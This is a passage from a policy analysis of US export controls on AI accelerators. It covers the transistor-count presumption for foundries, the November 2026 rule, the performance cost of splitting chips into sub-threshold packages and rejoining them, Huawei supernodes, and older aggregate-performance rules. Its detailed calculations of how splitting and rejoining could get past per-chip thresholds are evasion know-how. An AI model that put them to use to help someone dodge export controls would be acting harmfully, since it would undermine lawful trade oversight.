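| Foundry | A foundry that packages the die itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | It confirms the transistor count of the finished package |
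| OSAT company | 24 companies that BIS listed by name | It confirms the transistor count of the finished package |

BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. Under the original text, a designer would have it for only 180 days after applying for approval, starting from 13 April 2026, though BIS replaced dates in this note that same month. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country cannot join either list, because BIS thought they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

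For the foundry and the OSAT company, the finished package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it contains no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no separate figure for 2028. The increases presumably allow for rising transistor counts in ordinary processors, such as those in phones and laptops, which rarely use this kind of memory.

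### Counting transistors

Nobody counts the transistors on the die. BIS uses an approximation:

transistors on a die ≈ transistor density of the process × area of the die.

The company then adds up the results for the dies in the package. The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, and the designer may in fact have used fewer. BIS publishes no density for each process, so the following examples assume 140 million per square millimetre, a plausible value for a 5-nanometre-class process. A die of 120 square millimetres then counts as:

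140 million × 120 = 16.8 billion transistors.

This is well below 30 billion. If an OSAT company puts two such dies in one package, the total is:

16.8 billion + 16.8 billion = 33.6 billion.

Each die passes in its own package, but the two fail when packaged together. In 2027 the two-die package would pass if it had no high-bandwidth memory, because its 33.6 billion transistors are below the 35 billion limit.

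| Package, at 140 million transistors per mm² | Logic area (mm²) | Transistor count | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 120 mm² die | 120 | 16.8 billion | Yes |
| Two 120 mm² dies | 240 | 33.6 billion | No |
| A whole H100 | 814 | 114 billion | No |
| A quarter of an H100 | 204 | 28.6 billion | Yes |
| A tenth of an H100 | 81 | 11.4 billion | Yes |

The formula gives 114 billion transistors for the H100, while Nvidia states 80 billion. The overestimate disadvantages designers who leave space between transistors, but the count is easy to check because a foundry needs only the die's area and the transistor density of its process, which it already knows.

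The quarter of an H100 passes the transistor count even though its TPP of 3,960 and density of 19.4 bring it within 3A090.a. A chip that overcomes the presumption can still fall within the entry under the ordinary tests, and its designer still has to report its performance honestly. At the assumed density, 30 billion transistors take up 214 square millimetres, and an H100-class design of that size would have a TPP of about 4,150. The count is therefore a reasonable screen for chips near the 4,800 limit but a poor one for small, dense chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800.

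The transistor limit is much stricter for designers who try to pass the performance density test by adding area. That approach can take roughly 3,000 square millimetres of logic, which would count as 420 billion transistors at 5 nanometres. Even the H20, which has the same die as the H100, would count as almost four times the limit. Nvidia can sell such a chip because BIS accepts Nvidia's own figures. A designer who depends on the transistor count has to keep the package small, so it can satisfy both tests more easily by splitting a processor into separate packages.

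### Why the packager has to vouch for the count

A foundry could apply the formula to each die as it leaves the factory, but with the two 120-square-millimetre dies, it might not know about the second one, which another foundry could have made. The packaging company is the first to have all the dies, and to do its work it must know how many there are and whether memory goes in beside them.

Even an honest count is of little use if the packager can't be trusted, so BIS accepts counts only from companies it has vetted or from foundries that do the packaging themselves in acceptable places. If a designer who is neither approved nor authorised wants bare dies delivered to an unknown packager, the foundry must treat them as controlled, however small they are. This closes the gap for bare dies much more firmly than any lower threshold could, because a threshold would have to be low enough to allow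 for every possible number of dies in a package.

To avoid controlling the same product twice, BIS doesn't apply the presumption to items already classified under 4A090 or three related entries for computers. The presumption therefore mainly affects foundries that ship circuits to designers and OSAT companies. The rule creates some paperwork for foundries, but relatively few of them can make such chips, and BIS considered them best placed to report on a much larger number of customers.

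### What changed in November 2026

Chinese designers could not become approved or authorised, but the transistor-count rule still let them legally use foreign foundries. They could order a die with a modest transistor count and have TSMC or a listed OSAT company package it. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies had received chips without a licence after independent packaging and testing firms confirmed that the products were outside the controls.

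The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed this possibility for many designers. Morrison Foerster explain that whether a designer is affected depends on where it is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) lists the affected places as the country groups that include China, Russia and other states of concern, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A count by the foundry or the OSAT company can no longer overcome the presumption for designers there; only the designer's own status can. A Singaporean company with no Chinese parent can presumably still ask BIS to approve it, but a Chinese company normally needs an export licence.

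This article describes the rule's purpose as stopping Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia, dividing transistor counts to get below the limit, and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make the chips. That would be the clearest reference yet to splitting as an actual practice, but the article names no company that did this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule describes the aim more generally, as oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories in third countries. The article is therefore better evidence of concern among officials and the industry than of actual splitting.

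The foundries reacted at once. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times citing two people familiar with the matter, describes TSMC's instructions to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers are generally limited to 28- and 40-nanometre processes and may not use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

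TSMC's ban on advanced packaging matters because the presumption doesn't cover planar dies at 28 or 40 nanometres. Without the ban, a designer could have tried to join several planar dies in one package, exploiting the weakness in the density test for packages with no applicable die area. TSMC also checks parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. These checks address the kind of deception that apparently took place in the Sophgo case, which a transistor count alone would not detect.

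Samsung also suspended some shipments. 박 cites a Financial Times report that Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip business, but adds that not all of their chips are affected and that the scale of the suspension is unconfirmed. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also paused deliveries to some non-Chinese designers while it reviewed compliance.

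Splitting is now nearly useless to a Chinese designer who wants advanced dies from a foreign foundry without a licence. A tenth of an H100 faces the same presumption as a whole one, but so does a phone processor. Xiaomi said the phone chip it introduced in 2025 had 19 billion transistors, so a transistor count could have shown that it was not a large accelerator. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) names televisions and cars among the other products at risk, because the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old and widely used. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected Washington to license consumer phone chips but warned that the delay could seriously disrupt production. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and makers of ordinary chips seem likely to object.

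### Small packages and Chinese dies

Designers in other countries can still use the transistor count, which applies to each package separately. If a designer put each tenth of an H100 in its own package, an approved OSAT company could truthfully confirm that all ten packages are below 30 billion transistors, and each would also be outside 3A090. The OSAT company does not have to add up the counts across packages. The quarterly reports to BIS, which include quantities, cover authorised designers but not everyone who relies on a transistor count.

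A Chinese buyer would need a designer elsewhere that was willing to develop such a chip. If the designer was a front company, the foundry's checks on ownership might expose it. If it was an independent business selling a small accelerator to anyone, the foundry would have no false statement to find. The seller could then export the packages to China without a licence under 3A090, although it would still need one to export them to Huawei or other companies on the Entity List.

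The presumption has even less effect on dies made in China. SMIC, now Huawei's main foundry, does not ask an approved OSAT company to confirm a transistor count before handing a die to Huawei, and a Chinese packaging plant can join as many dies as its equipment allows. Huawei can therefore put two or four SMIC dies in an Ascend package without any foreign foundry having to decide what the finished chip will be. US controls limit this production by restricting the supply of chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory.

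## Rejoining separate packages on boards and in servers

A buyer could lawfully import the ten small packages of a divided H100, but would then have to join them on boards or in servers. How much performance the buyer loses depends on the links between the packages and on how programmers divide the work.

### What changes outside the package

The contacts under a package are usually close to a millimetre apart, about ten times the spacing of the bumps that attach a die to an organic substrate, so about a hundredth as many contacts fit in the same area. Designers compensate by sending data faster over each wire, which takes more power. Arunkumar and colleagues estimated in 2017 that moving a bit across a board takes twenty times as much energy as moving it within a package.

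Delays are also longer between packages than between dies in the same package. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that a tiny message takes 3.3 microseconds to pass between two GPUs in one server, and 2.8 to 3.7 microseconds between servers over InfiniBand, a network for supercomputers. A memory read that crosses between the two dies of a B300 takes only about 0.2 microseconds longer than a local one.

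Splitting also divides the memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so if it were split into ten equal pieces, each would have 8. The weights of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, take up 141 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. They fit on two H100s but need at least 18 of the small pieces. But a maker cannot divide an H100's five memory stacks among ten packages. If each package gets one whole stack, the ten together have twice the H100's memory and bandwidth. This helps with inference, but the maker needs twice as many memory stacks, which are scarce.

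### The cost of sharing one layer

Tensor parallelism comes closest to making several chips behave as one. The chips split the arithmetic of every layer of the model and exchange results before starting the next step. Because they exchange results many times for each piece of text, they need faster links than other methods require.

A language model represents each token, a word or part of one, as a list of h numbers, where h is the width of the layer. In the standard design, a layer has an attention block, which relates the token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes it separately. Together they contain about 12h² weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a layer needs 24h² operations per token. If the pieces have a total speed of F operations per second:

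computing time = 24h² / F.

Each of the n pieces holds 1/n of the weights in both blocks. At the end of a block, every piece has a partial result of h numbers, and the pieces add these together. At two bytes per number, the result takes up 2h bytes. With the usual procedure each piece sends 2(n − 1)/n times that amount, and it does so twice per layer:

data sent by each piece = 2 × 2(n − 1)/n × 2h = 8h(n − 1)/n bytes.

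If each piece can send B bytes per second, dividing the communication time by the computing time gives:

ratio = (n − 1)/n × F / (3hB).

For an H100 cut into ten, F is 989 trillion operations per second. With h = 8,192, the width of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the results are:

- at 450 gigabytes per second each way, the H100's own link speed, a ratio of about 0.08;
- at 50 gigabytes per second, typical of a fast network card, a ratio of about 0.72.

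The pieces would thus take 8 per cent longer than the undivided chip in the first case and 72 per cent longer in the second.

These figures assume that the pieces never compute and communicate at the same time, and that their arithmetic units run at full speed when they compute. Real chips often reach only about half their peak speed, which doubles the computing time and halves the ratio. The formula also covers only the forward pass, in which the model produces its output. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights. This pass needs twice the arithmetic but about the same communication, so the ratios for a whole training step fall to about 0.05 and 0.48. The formula leaves out the fixed delay of each exchange, which would raise the ratios and matters when the pieces process only a few tokens at a time.

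A buyer who wants the power of many H100s loses less speed by using pieces, because whole H100s must also communicate with each other. Eight H100s sharing a layer have a ratio of communication time to computing time of 0.63. Eighty pieces with the same total computing speed, each with full H100 links, have a ratio of 0.71, which makes them about 5 per cent slower overall.

### Other ways to divide the work

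Programmers can hide some of the communication time by splitting a batch of text in two and computing on one half while the packages exchange results for the other. With perfect overlap, communication that takes less time than the computation would add no delay. This overlap is hard to achieve, partly because the exchange can occupy some of the arithmetic units.

Pipeline parallelism needs far less communication than tensor parallelism. Each piece holds a run of consecutive layers and passes only the finished list of 2h bytes to the next piece. For a model with L layers, the ratio is F/(12hLB). With 80 layers and links of 50 gigabytes per second, that is about 0.0025, nearly 300 times lower. However, the last piece sits idle at the start of each batch and the first sits idle at the end. With ten pieces and a batch in 40 parts, a simple schedule leaves each piece idle about 18 per cent of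 the time. Pipelining also does not speed up answers for a single user, since every token must still pass through all the pieces in turn.

Mixture-of-experts models can be divided by placing different experts on different pieces. In DeepSeek-V3, a model of this type, each token goes to nine experts per layer. According to Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek, each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, which makes 27h bytes per token. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token over 61 layers, or almost exactly 12h² per layer, so the computing time is about the same as in the formula above. If f is the speed of one piece:

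ratio = 27h/B ÷ 24h²/f = 27f / (24hB).

The ratio does not depend on the number of pieces, because each added piece brings its own link. With DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168 and links of 50 gigabytes per second, the ratio is about 0.31 for tenths of an H100 and 3.1 for whole H100s. Splitting a chip therefore makes communication easier for this kind of model if each piece has a link as fast as the whole chip's.

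### A measured test with small chips

The closest real test of rejoined small chips is in *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026). It used the Blackhole, a chip that the American company Tenstorrent designed for joining with others. The chip's link circuits are on its main die, and chips pass data to their neighbours without a separate switch. Four trays of eight chips make up a machine called the Galaxy.

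Jiang and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one chip and on eight. They then slowed the communication between the eight chips to imitate an ordinary network between servers.

| Eight chips compared with one | Fast links | Slow links |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of processing a 32,000-token prompt | 5.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Speed of generating text for eight users | 5.9 times | 2.4 times |
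| Share of generation time spent on exchanges | 6.5% | 62.6% |
| Users that fit in memory | 11.3 times | 11.3 times |

The memory left after storing the weights grew faster than the number of chips because the eight chips share one copy. For text generation, delay mattered more than bandwidth. The chips exchange only kilobytes at a time, but they do it 130 to 484 times per step, depending on the model. One small exchange among eight chips took 21 microseconds over the fast links and 257 over the slow ones. On models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which need more exchanges, the slow links cut the machine's output by 50 to 67 per cent.

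The test has limits as evidence on export controls. It covers inference but not training, and one of the researchers works for Tenstorrent. The Blackhole's listed peak gives it a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 limit. But in the prompt test, one chip reached only 45 trillion operations per second, about 7 per cent of its peak and less than 5 per cent of an H100's. Chips that computed faster would have spent a larger share of their time exchanging the same data.

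Prices give a rough idea of what joining chips costs. Tenstorrent lists a single Blackhole card at $1,399, while the Galaxy costs about $5,000 per chip. The difference covers the chassis, power supply and host computer as well as the links. Even so, Jiang and colleagues found that the Galaxy produced 1.07 to 2.24 times as much text per dollar as a server with eight larger Nvidia workstation GPUs. With slow links, it lost that advantage in all 36 configurations.

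Modelling studies suggest that small packages can also work for training. *ChipLight* (2026) modelled clusters with a fixed total speed equal to that of about 8,000 H100s. Small packages with optical links matched the throughput of large multi-die packages, although clusters with large packages were much cheaper. Shrinking each die to a quarter of its size lowered the cluster's cost by about 23 per cent, but the smaller dies had to exchange more data. For inference, *RPU* (2026) proposes joining many packages on boards, mainly to gain memory bandwidth, and estimates more than twice the bandwidth of current GPUs at the same power. Neither design exists as hardware.

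### DeepSeek-V3 and slow links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links. The H800 is a whole chip rather than a piece of one, but this training run shows how far programmers can compensate for slow links. Each H800 has a nominal link speed of 200 gigabytes per second to other GPUs in its server, of which about 160 is usable. Its network card connects it to other servers at a nominal 50 gigabytes per second, of which about 40 is usable.

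At these speeds tensor parallelism is expensive. By the formula above, eight H800s sharing a layer of DeepSeek-V3's width have a ratio of 1.6, compared with 0.7 for eight H100s. Zhao and colleagues describe what DeepSeek did instead:

- It did not use tensor parallelism for training. It divided the model into a pipeline and spread the experts over many GPUs.
- It overlapped the exchanges for one part of a batch with the computing for another.
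- It placed the experts in groups, one group per server, and restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster links inside the server then pass it on.
- It sent tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format, which halved the data on the outward trip.

The exchanges still took up computing resources, with up to 20 of each GPU's 132 arithmetic blocks handling communication during training. Pipeline idle time was about 10 per cent of each step. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the GPUs' peak 16-bit speed spent on useful model arithmetic, was 39 to 44 per cent, depending on how one counts attention. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model, trained on H100s with full-speed links. DeepSeek's figure is slightly inflated because the GPUs did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the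 peak speed, but the slower links clearly did not prevent efficient training.

DeepSeek had to design the model around the hardware to achieve this. A buyer training a conventional dense model, in which every weight processes every token, could not have used the expert-placement methods. Slow links also limit how quickly a model can answer one user. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with links of 50 gigabytes per second, the exchanges between experts alone would limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. At 900 gigabytes per second, the link speed in Nvidia's newer rack systems, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. This speed matters for reasoning models because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

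### Huawei's supernodes

Huawei has built unusually fast links to make up for weaker chips. Its supernodes are groups of servers that work as one computer. Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, who acknowledges that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but is confident in the products once the chips are joined.

The CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910C packages, which together can do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 290 H100s. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only communication equipment. According to Zuo and colleagues, each of its 48 servers has seven switch chips and another 112 connect the servers, making 448 in total, or more than one per package. With these switches, bandwidth between packages in different servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within a server, and the extra delay is under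 one microsecond.

In Huawei's tests with DeepSeek-R1, each package generated 1,943 tokens per second, and DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 for each H800 in its service. Generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is nearly the same for the two chips, at about 3,200 gigabytes per second for Huawei's and 3,350 for the H800, so output per unit of computing power overstates Huawei's advantage. The similar output shows that the much slower network between DeepSeek's servers did not greatly reduce total output, even though it limits the speed for each user.

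Later systems join more chips. The table compares them with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in one rack.

| System | Accelerators | 8-bit operations per second, each (trillions) | Total (quadrillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | About 5,000 | About 360 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | About 1,500 | About 580 |
| Atlas 950, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
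| Ascend 960 supernode | 4,096 | About 2,000 | About 8,000 |

An Atlas 950 accelerator has a fifth of the speed of one of Nvidia's, but the whole Atlas system is nominally almost three times as fast as Nvidia's. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists 2 terabytes per second of link bandwidth for one version of the Ascend 950. If that figure counts both directions, and the chip runs at half its 8-bit speed on 16-bit numbers, eight of them sharing a layer of width 8,192 have a ratio of 0.14, compared with 0.63 for eight H100s (lower is better). ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Huawei cut the delay of each network hop from 2 microseconds to 0.2.

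So far the systems have been smaller than Huawei first announced. In September 2025 Huawei (2025) promised 8,192 accelerators for the Atlas 950 and 15,488 for the Atlas 960. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* described the Atlas 950 as filling 128 racks and 1,000 square metres. The machine Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 had 16 racks and 1,024 accelerators, though 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, still gives 8,192 as the maximum. The Ascend 960 supernode Huawei presented in September has 4,096 accelerators.

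TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers have more than 1,000 Huawei supernodes with the older 910C, that the Ascend 950 version is in commercial use, and that the first 960 chips are due in early 2027. Huawei began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas cloud customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

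Huawei's claims about training efficiency are harder to assess. 林, in *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程*, reports that communication takes more than 40 per cent of training time in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators built from ordinary eight-chip servers. In a Huawei simulation, supernodes of about 4,000 accelerators raised the cluster's MFU 2.75-fold. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, gives a smaller improvement from Huawei's links, from 20 to 35 per cent, or 1.75-fold. If communication takes 40 per cent of a job's time, eliminating it would make the job only 1.67 times as fast. For a 2.75-fold gain, communication would have to take at least 64 per cent of the time, or something else would have to improve too. The smaller figure is more plausible, but 林 notes that nobody outside Huawei has verified the simulation.

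Joining so many chips takes a lot of power. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, roughly four times as much as a GB200 NVL72, for about 1.6 times the 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 2.5 times the energy per operation. Much of the difference comes from Huawei's older manufacturing process, but the links contribute too. Nvidia's electrical links work over copper only up to about a metre, according to 陶, so the company puts its 72 GPUs in one rack. Huawei uses copper inside racks and optical fibre between them, and each fibre link needs modules that convert electrical signals to light and back.

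For the 4,096-chip system, Huawei moved this conversion to within a few centimetres of the accelerators. It says that 5,500 of the new optical units replace at least 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That saving is about 134 watts per accelerator. For comparison, Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, reports that Nvidia is preparing racks that will each draw 600 kilowatts in 2027. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report that Nvidia also plans to use optics to connect the racks in its multi-rack NVL576 and NVL1152 systems.

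### How small the pieces can be

The loss from splitting depends on how fast a link the designer can give each piece, so there is no fixed size at which splitting stops working. In the first example, each tenth of an H100 had the full 450 gigabytes per second, so the ten pieces together had ten times the H100's total link speed. A small die may not have room for such a fast link, because link circuits usually sit along the die's edge and share that space with the memory connections. A die with a tenth of the area has only about a third of the edge length.

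The table shows the tensor-parallel ratio for an H100 under three assumptions about the links, again with a width of 8,192.

| Pieces | TPP of each | Every piece has 450 GB/s | Link speed in proportion to edge length | Pieces share 450 GB/s equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,960 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1,580 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 450 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 160 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 8.9 |

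If the penalty is considered prohibitive once the pieces spend more time communicating than computing, the limit is a communication-to-computing time ratio of 1. Pieces that share the H100's links reach this limit at about 12 pieces, each with a TPP of roughly 1,300. That is slightly below 1,600, the TPP below which BIS does not control dense chips, so the existing floor is reasonable against pieces with modest links. If link speed instead scales with edge length, the limit is about 125 pieces, each with a TPP of around 125.

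Such tiny pieces would be impractical for other reasons. Each needs its own package, memory and power supply, and the fixed delay of each exchange grows with the number of chips in the group. I expect a designer would stop at a few dozen pieces per H100 at most. Good links can easily handle ten pieces, which is enough to fall outside 3A090. Pipelining and mixture-of-experts models make the split even easier.

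### Controls on links and switches

Regulators could bring back a limit on link speed and apply it to every accelerator, whatever its TPP, instead of further lowering the limit on each piece. The link circuits are inside the package, so a buyer cannot add faster ones later. Link speed matters most to buyers who want large groups of chips to work closely together. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) modelled the training of GPT-3 on 16,384 H100s in groups of 256, and estimated that raising the link speed from 900 gigabytes to 2 terabytes per second would cut the training time by 37 per cent.

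However, the limit could not be very low, because ordinary processors, storage and network cards use PCI Express, the standard connection for cards in a server, and its fifth version already carries 63 gigabytes per second each way. At that speed, the ten-piece H100 has a tensor-parallel ratio of about 0.57. It would lose more than a third of the H100's speed in the forward pass, or less if communication overlapped with computation.

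The buyer could also get around a per-package limit by using more packages. This does not help with tensor parallelism. With a mixture-of-experts model, however, ten pieces at the limit have ten times the link speed of one large chip at the limit, and can use all of it. A limit on link speed divided by TPP would avoid this, because splitting a chip and its links equally leaves the ratio unchanged. If BIS set that limit at the H100's level, each tenth of an H100 could have a link speed of only 45 gigabytes per second, and its tensor-parallel ratio would be 0.80. But BIS would still have to exempt network chips, and a maker of small accelerators might try to qualify for the exemption.

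Switches look easier to control, because few companies make the fastest ones and a system such as the CloudMatrix 384 needs more switch chips than accelerators. Refusing to export Nvidia's switches would hurt buyers of Nvidia accelerators, whose fastest links depend on them, but would do little to stop a design like the Galaxy, in which each chip passes data on to the next. Huawei uses its own link system, UnifiedBus, and has published its specifications so that other companies can build compatible products. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor at the July conference in Shanghai showed a supernode. Chinese companies are also among the largest makers of optical modules, so US controls on those modules would mostly affect American buyers.

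Link controls would work best against foreign-made pieces whose links are fixed before export. The current rules do nothing about dense chips with a TPP below 1,600. Link controls would at least slow those chips down, though DeepSeek's experience suggests that a capable buyer would recover much of the lost performance. Above that level, refusing to license the pieces is the stronger measure, because buyers who cannot get the chips cannot join them. Neither control has much direct effect on Ascend chips that China makes and connects itself.

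## Rules that add up a whole computer, shipment or data centre

A dense chip with a TPP just under 1,600 is outside 3A090, no matter how many of them a buyer connects. To restrict that buyer, regulators have to count something larger than a chip. US rules have at various times used a single computer, a hall full of racks, a country's imports and a data centre's customers as the unit. A larger unit usually makes splitting less useful, but several of these rules don't count small chips at all.

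### Composite Theoretical Performance

In the 1990s the United States and its allies limited computer exports by Composite Theoretical Performance, or CTP, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The exporter first worked out the theoretical performance (TP) of each processor. This was its rate of operations times a factor for the length of the numbers, 1/3 + bits/96, which is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit ones. The exporter then added up the processors, starting with the fastest:

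CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each C is a discount for how well the added processor was linked to the rest. If the processors shared memory, C was 0.75. If each had its own memory, the exporter used:

C = c × k

The factor k was the speed of the processor's data channels divided by 20 megabytes per second, capped at 1. The factor c was 0.75 for the 2nd to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that.

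Take processors that add up to 4,000 Mtops, each with its own memory. Four processors of 1,000 with fast links have a CTP of 1,000 + 3 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 3,250. Other arrangements give these results:

| Arrangement | CTP (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| One processor of 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Four of 1,000, links of 20 MB/s or more | 3,250 |
| Four of 1,000, links of 5 MB/s | 1,563 |
| 100 of 40, links of 20 MB/s or more | 2,386 |
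| 1,000 of 4, links of 20 MB/s or more | 1,412 |

The discount sensibly allowed for the speed that processors lose when they exchange data, but it was the same for every program and every link above 20 megabytes per second. A designer who split a machine into a thousand pieces therefore cut its calculated performance by 65 per cent, even if users lost far less. A rule like this rewards splitting whenever the discount exceeds the real loss.

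The more serious problem was that the sum left out processors that communicated only over a local area network, the kind that connects computers in an office. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker at NASA joined 16 ordinary personal computers over such a network and ran them as one parallel machine, which they called Beowulf. Anyone could copy the method with computers that needed no licence. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* that limits on single machines could not stop countries from clustering uncontrolled ones.

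The government mostly responded by raising the limits. For civilian buyers in countries such as China, the limit rose from 7,000 Mtops in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. Ordinary computers were also getting faster, so officials would have had to raise it even without clusters.

### Adjusted Peak Performance and entry 4A003

In 2006 BIS replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP, which is still in use. It has no discount for links:

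APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which are built to work on long lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop.

AMD (2026) lists the APP of its server processors for exporters. One of them, the EPYC 7763, has 64 cores, each of which can do 16 such operations per cycle at up to 3.5 billion cycles per second. That makes 3.584 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 1.0752, the value AMD lists. Two of these processors sharing memory in one server have a combined APP of about 2.15.

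Because APP is a plain sum, splitting a processor inside one computer does not change the computer's APP. The exporter has to add together processors that share memory through hardware or that purpose-built hardware connects in other ways. But the exporter does not add processors connected only by an ordinary network, so APP did not solve the problem of clusters.

Entry 4A003 of the control list applies this measure to computers, with a limit of 70 weighted teraflops in recent versions. Paragraph 4A003.c extends the limit to circuit boards designed for "enhancing performance by aggregation of processors" if their combined APP would exceed it. According to a note, the paragraph is meant for boards that are each below the limit and "shipped as unintegrated" assemblies. A seller therefore can't avoid the control by taking a computer apart and exporting the boards. Entry 4A090, the newer one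 for AI hardware, has no such paragraph. It covers a computer only if at least one circuit inside reaches the per-chip limit by itself.

This older entry might even cover a divided H100. An H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it an APP of about 20, so eight have about 160. If a maker split the eight into 80 pieces and joined them in one server with shared memory, the server would still have an APP of about 160. It could need a licence under 4A003 even though each piece is too small to be covered by 3A090.

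An APP limit is easy to avoid because APP is based on 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models hardly use. The B300 does only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so its APP is about 0.4, or 1.2 at the higher weight. AMD's EPYC 9965, a general-purpose processor, has an APP of 5.391. A designer of small AI accelerators would probably leave out 64-bit units anyway to save space.

BIS could keep the wording of 4A003.c but replace APP with TPP. Eight small boards with a TPP of 1,500 each would then count as 12,000, whether the seller shipped them in one server or in eight boxes. But nearly every data-centre accelerator is designed for use in groups, so BIS would also have to specify how many boards to add up. It could use the largest configuration the maker supports, though for some products that is thousands of boards.

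### The supercomputer definition

In October 2022 BIS also began to control what goes into Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), which is enough room for 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold.

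An exporter needs a licence if it knows that certain items will go into such a machine in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The list of items is unusually broad and includes chips under 3A991, a low-level entry that covers processors doing at least 8 trillion operations per second and normally requires no licence for China. A tenth of an H100 does nearly 200 trillion at 8 bits. So the pieces of the ten-piece H100, which are outside 3A090, need a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer is collecting enough of them for a supercomputer.

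Splitting the chips is a poor way around this rule. The pieces can do as much arithmetic in total as the whole chips, and they would have to take up more than eight times as much room for splitting to make a difference, since 1,500 H100s fit into fewer than 50 racks. It would be easier for the buyer to spread the racks out, because a somewhat longer optical link slows the connection only a little and floor space is cheap compared with accelerators.

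The choice of arithmetic is again a weakness, but a smaller one than in 4A003. The B300 is nearly useless for 64-bit work, yet about 2,700 of them reach the 32-bit limit. To exploit this weakness, a designer would have to remove most 32-bit arithmetic too. That is possible because training relies mainly on 16-bit and 8-bit multiplication, though some steps still need 32 bits.

### The cluster in the 2023 reporting order

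President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters to the government but did not restrict them. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, that could together do 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the cluster. The order did not specify the bit length of these operations, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,000 at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

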